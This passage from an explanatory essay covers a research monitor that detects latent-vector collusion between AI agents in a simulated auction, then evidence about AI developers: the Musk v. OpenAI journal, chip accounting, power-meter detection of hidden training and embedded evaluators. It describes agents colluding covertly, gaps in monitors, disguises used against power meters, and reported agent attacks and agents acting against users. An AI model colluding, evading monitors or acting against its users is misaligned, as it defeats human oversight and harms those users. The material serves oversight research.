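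A readable translation can still be wrong. The engineer could check it by giving the reviewer the English text instead of the vector and seeing whether the reviewer acts the same way. Different behavior would probably mean that the translation missed something, but the translation could be false even if the behavior matched, as with the hexagon.

### A monitor for latent messages

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for a company that hosts agents and can record the vectors they exchange. The monitor learns what normal messages look like and needs no examples of collusion for training. It checks whether a message is unusual, whether it pushes the receiver toward a harmful action, and whether it contains unfamiliar features.

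For the first question, the monitor compares each of the m numbers in a record of the exchange with its average μ_j and standard deviation σ_j in normal messages:

S₁ = (1/m) Σ ((x_j − μ_j) / σ_j)²

For the second, it compares the receiver's probabilities for each possible action after the message (p) with those in a matching case without the suspect message (q). The experiment took place in an auction, where collusion meant keeping bids low, so the score was

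S₂ = max(0, average bid under q − average bid under p) + 5 × KL(p, q)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a bidder can offer 50 or 60 credits. Without the message, it offers 60 with a probability of 0.8, and with the message, 0.2. Its average bid falls from 58 to 52, and the divergence is 0.83, so S₂ = 6 + 5 × 0.83 ≈ 10.2. The divergence also catches messages that change the pattern of bids but not their average.

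The last part uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few features chosen from a larger collection. Here it can use at most 16 features at a time, which is few enough that researchers can sometimes work out what each one represents. The monitor's score rises if the autoencoder rebuilds the message badly, or if the message activates features that are rare or absent in normal messages. Kaur and colleagues intend this part to help people interpret an alarm, not to raise one by itself. In the version with the best results, a message is flagged only if it exceeds a threshold on each score in turn.

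In the simulated auction, some bidders belonged to a cartel. The researchers prepared a fixed vector that made the lowest bid more likely, and sent it from one cartel member to another. They also told the receiver to expect a private message and work out the strategy behind it. The auction's revenue fell by 11 to 12 credits compared with independent bidding for three of the four model families, and hardly changed for the fourth.

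The table shows average AUROCs for the first two tests and the range across eight settings for the third.

| Test | Unusual message | Effect on bids | Autoencoder | All three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver use the same model | 0.758 | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.993 |
| Sender and receiver use different models | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.854 |
| 25 to 100 bidders, same model | 0.500–0.667 | 1.000 | 0.500–0.667 | 0.917–1.000 |

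For pairs with different models, the researchers first used normal messages to train a converter between the two kinds of vector. The lower scores suggest that the conversion loses some of the evidence.

The figures of 0.993 and 0.854 measure the detection of both latent collusion and cartels that coordinated in public text. The test with up to 100 bidders counts only latent collusion. There, the effect on bids separated the cases perfectly by itself, while the other two scores were at or not far above chance. But the researchers had designed the vector to lower bids and the monitor looked for lower bids, so perfect separation was easier to achieve than it seems. The lowest score, 0.917, comes from a setting with only two groups of test cases.

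The researchers also checked only the 10 or 20 scheduled exchanges between cartel members, under collusive and harmless conditions. The monitor therefore did not have to find the cartel among the 9,900 ordered pairs of sender and receiver that 100 bidders form. A real host would not have such a schedule. It could check every latent message that bidders send, but checking more harmless messages would cause more false alarms.

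Because the host controls the channel, it can also intervene. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the suspect messages and the senders' decisions with ones from matching normal runs, the share of very low bids fell by 47 percentage points. Instructing the colluders to act independently reduced it by only 2 points. The replacement restored normal bidding completely, but it was bound to, because the normal runs were also the standard of comparison.

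To use such a monitor on the shop's team, the engineer would first have to decide which outcome counts as harmful, such as approving a change without the payment test. A rerun without the coder's vector might show that the vector had changed the reviewer's decision, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether it was, for example, a request to let a faulty change through or a report that the lead had already run the test. The autoencoder might show that the message had unfamiliar features, but Kaur and colleagues report only how well these features separate the cases, not what any of them represents.

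## What can outsiders infer about the developers of AI systems?

An agent's behaviour depends partly on decisions by the company that built it, such as what to train the model to do, which tests to run and when to release it. Outsiders can study these decisions through evidence similar to what agents leave, such as the messages and sometimes private reflections that staff write, and the power that the company's data centres draw. They can also compare the company's actions with its promises.

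How much outsiders can learn about a developer depends on their powers. A court can order a company to hand over private documents and can question its leaders under oath. A regulator can demand records that concern the rules it enforces. A rival state can gather intelligence or, under an agreement, send inspectors. The public mostly sees what the company, its staff or one of these outsiders publishes.

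### A private journal in court

Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had persuaded him to pay for a charity and then turned it into a business. His lawyers obtained emails, text messages and hundreds of pages of a journal that Brockman had kept since 2010. Mint's *The secret diary that has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud* reports that Brockman testified that he wrote the journal only for himself, and that he described its style as "chain of thought".

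Both kinds of text can reveal more than a public statement because the writer is working something out rather than addressing an opponent. They also mix decisions with ideas the writer considered and dropped.

Brockman wrote in one entry, "What will take me to $1B?" Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about money, but weaker evidence that he planned to convert the nonprofit, because he might have asked the same question while deciding whether to stay. Brockman said he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life.

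TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes another passage, in which Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Brockman explained that he had been considering whether to remove Musk from the board, but that never happened, and Musk left voluntarily in February 2018. Taken literally, Brockman was condemning the theft of the nonprofit. A more damaging line in the passage is "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him", because Brockman accepts there that a complaint from Musk would be accurate. It isn't clear from the line whether he was describing a settled plan or the likely result of one he was still considering.

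### Selection and hindsight

Musk's lawyers chose which entries to quote, and OpenAI called their choices misleading. The judge nevertheless cited the journal when she allowed the case to go to trial. The Next Web reports that Brockman called the nonprofit mission "a lie" in the entries. Those two words alone don't show whether he thought the mission was already a lie or feared that it would become one.

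Hundreds of pages written during a stressful period will probably contain some damaging sentences whether or not the writer planned to deceive anyone. A few such sentences are therefore weak evidence of intent to deceive, just as a few alarms are weak evidence when a monitor has checked thousands of messages. Knowing how often Brockman returned to the idea and what he did afterwards would be more informative.

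OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) illustrates how selecting parts of a record can change the impression it gives. Musk's filing summarised remarks he had made in 2017 as a wish to keep OpenAI "essentially philanthropic". OpenAI published a longer excerpt, in which he also discussed changing the nonprofit into a company.

OpenAI also selected which evidence to publish. Fortune (2024) reported that, within days of the lawsuit, OpenAI published emails in which Musk supported a for-profit plan and insisted on raising billions of dollars. OpenAI later said that Musk had created a for-profit company in 2017 as a proposed new structure, and had left when he did not get majority ownership and full control. These documents help show what Musk wanted, but they don't show whether OpenAI's leaders were honest with him.

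The rules of evidence also limited what the jurors saw. Two days before the trial, Musk asked Brockman about a settlement. When Brockman suggested that Musk drop his claims against individuals, Musk replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury because it concerned a settlement, but it appeared in a public filing, so the public could still use it to judge Musk's motives for suing.

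Hindsight affects how people read surviving documents. A reader in 2026 knows that OpenAI announced a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured it in 2025, so entries about conversion look like steps in a plan. But in 2017 the founders were considering several possible futures, including some in which Musk had control.

The verdict depended on what Musk could have known at the time. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that in court he compared his position to suspecting that someone might steal your car, which is different from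 knowing that they have.

In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limits and did not decide the allegations. The trial therefore produced no finding about what OpenAI's leaders had intended, despite three weeks of testimony and hundreds of exhibits.

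Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence about the company's internal condition. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, described Altman as saying one thing to one person and the opposite to another. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about his truthfulness. Similar accounts from several colleagues are stronger evidence than one complaint, but Toner and McCauley were on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, so they had their own decision to defend.

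### Letters and resignations

Staff sometimes speak out without a court order. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Musk's case to consider their arguments. One of them, Markov, told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot if Musk won. A statement that might cost its author money is more credible than one that might bring a reward. OpenAI pointed out that some of the twelve now worked for its competitor Anthropic.

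Even a sincere letter is a weaker signal than an internal document. Former employees may know little about decisions made after they left, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from giving details. People who sign letters are not a random sample of the staff. Several researchers left Anthropic in 2026 and warned publicly that AI threatened human survival. Their departures show that people with inside knowledge were worried enough to leave, but not how many colleagues agreed or whether the company had changed its plans.

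### Counting chips and chip-hours

Governments that agree to limit AI development would need evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that operators describe their declared work accurately and checking that they have no undeclared work. It proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence: security features built into AI chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical methods need considerable development. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they may fail if the few people who know about a violation are loyal or lie well.

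A verifier would first locate developers' AI chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips and partly because a large training run can be split across several small sites.

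The next step is compute accounting, which compares the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the verifier confirms declared work that used 6.9 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the remaining 300,000 chip-hours could provide about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. From 2023 until early 2025, the United States required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, over 200 times as many. The unexplained chip-hours are therefore far too few for a run of that size, unless chips at other sites contributed or the declared work needed less time than the operator claimed.

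A verifier could confirm declared work by repeating parts of it on computers that both sides trust. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers keep "training transcripts", which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes as saved copies of a model's weights from different points in its training. A verifier with the training data and code could then test whether training from one copy produces the next.

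Limiting data traffic can restrict what chips are used for. Chips that train a model together must exchange large updates, while chips that run a chatbot mainly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could serve a model to users but could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. The restriction would work even if inspectors never read the traffic.

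### Can a power meter recognise training?

During each step of training, a model processes examples, calculates how to change its weights, and then changes them. A model that only answers requests does just the first of these. Changing the weights causes a recognisable dip in the chip's power use. When many chips train together, they also alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls regularly.

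Researchers have measured these signals at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as temperature and power, in 1,404 runs. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around a chip's power cables, so that the operator's software could not falsify the reading. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre.

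| Study | Tested on | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models | 98.2% classified correctly | 43% of training detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | One chip, one small model | At least 99.9% of training detected | At least 99.9% detected |
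| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training detected at 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected |

Even so, if one run in a hundred were prohibited training, only about a quarter of the alarms from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be real, because it had a false-alarm rate of 3.06% and a recall of 98.9%.

For the simulated data centre, a 1% false-alarm rate in every five-minute period would mean about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a running alarm like the one that Rose and colleagues proposed for probes, with one factor for each period. The factor depends on p, which is roughly the share of harmless periods that score at least as high:

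e = 1 / (2√p)

An ordinary period with p = 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gives 5. The alarm goes off when the product of the factors exceeds 1,000. Five suspicious periods in a row are enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. In 2,000 simulated harmless days, the method raised three false alarms. It caught 87% of the runs with the hardest disguise within a day.

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. In the simulated data centre, only one family of disguises hid training from the meter most of the time. Small experiments suggest that a developer using it would need 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. A meter that sometimes misses hidden training could therefore still discourage it.

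Kimpson's monitor depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out an activity such as idling, the monitor usually raises constant alarms when the chip idles, and the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator trains a model while the verifier makes the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising alarms on permitted work. The verifier can test the monitor on known training, but this doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

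Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that recognising a computer's workload from its power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state. Newer results are more encouraging, but none comes from a working data centre with a determined opponent. Kimpson's experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters and did not test an operator who adapts the disguise to the monitor. The data-centre study used an untested model of how much power inference draws.

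### What the meters cannot show

An outsider with a power meter may be able to infer that training is taking place, but not what the model is learning. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could produce the same pattern of power use as training it to break into computers. The pattern itself is ambiguous because the data-centre meter detects any regular cycle, including those of some permitted work. Proposals for international agreements deliberately leave some of this information hidden, since developers and states want to protect their models, data and code.

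Under a treaty that limited only the size of training runs, the July attack on Hugging Face would probably have looked like permitted work. The agents were taking a test, so their chips were mainly running a finished model rather than training one. Even a perfect meter would have shown the company following the rules. Baker and colleagues make the general point that verifying compliance with a technical rule doesn't show whether the rule achieves its purpose.

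Meters also can't detect undeclared chips or show what a developer plans to do. A company that has bought thousands of chips could use them to train a model, serve customers or sell computing time. An outsider still needs documents or people's accounts to learn which of these the company intends.

### Calls for access from inside

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. In *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR wants investigators to establish:

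- which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards
- how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded
- whether they would have done worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause.

Investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, access to training data and the ability to rerun the models to answer these questions. They could then apply Ward and colleagues' test of intent, which the investigators of the July attack could not apply to the main model.

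### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

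Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Both companies have good reason to protect trade secrets, but the same information can be important for judging a model's risks.

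Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

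In October, Anthropic also gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would struggle even to read its internal documents. The investigators of the July attack had a similar problem, though their question was much narrower.

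That month OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators should be careful about treating silence from OpenAI's staff as a sign that nothing is wrong.

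On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The evaluators receive what OpenAI considers necessary for each assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers.

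Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. This covers much of what METR said an investigation would need. Testing still has limits, even with inside access. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

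Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The arrangement may therefore reveal more about the models than about the company's own priorities. The court in Musk's case could make Brockman's journal public without OpenAI's agreement, but Apollo has no such power.
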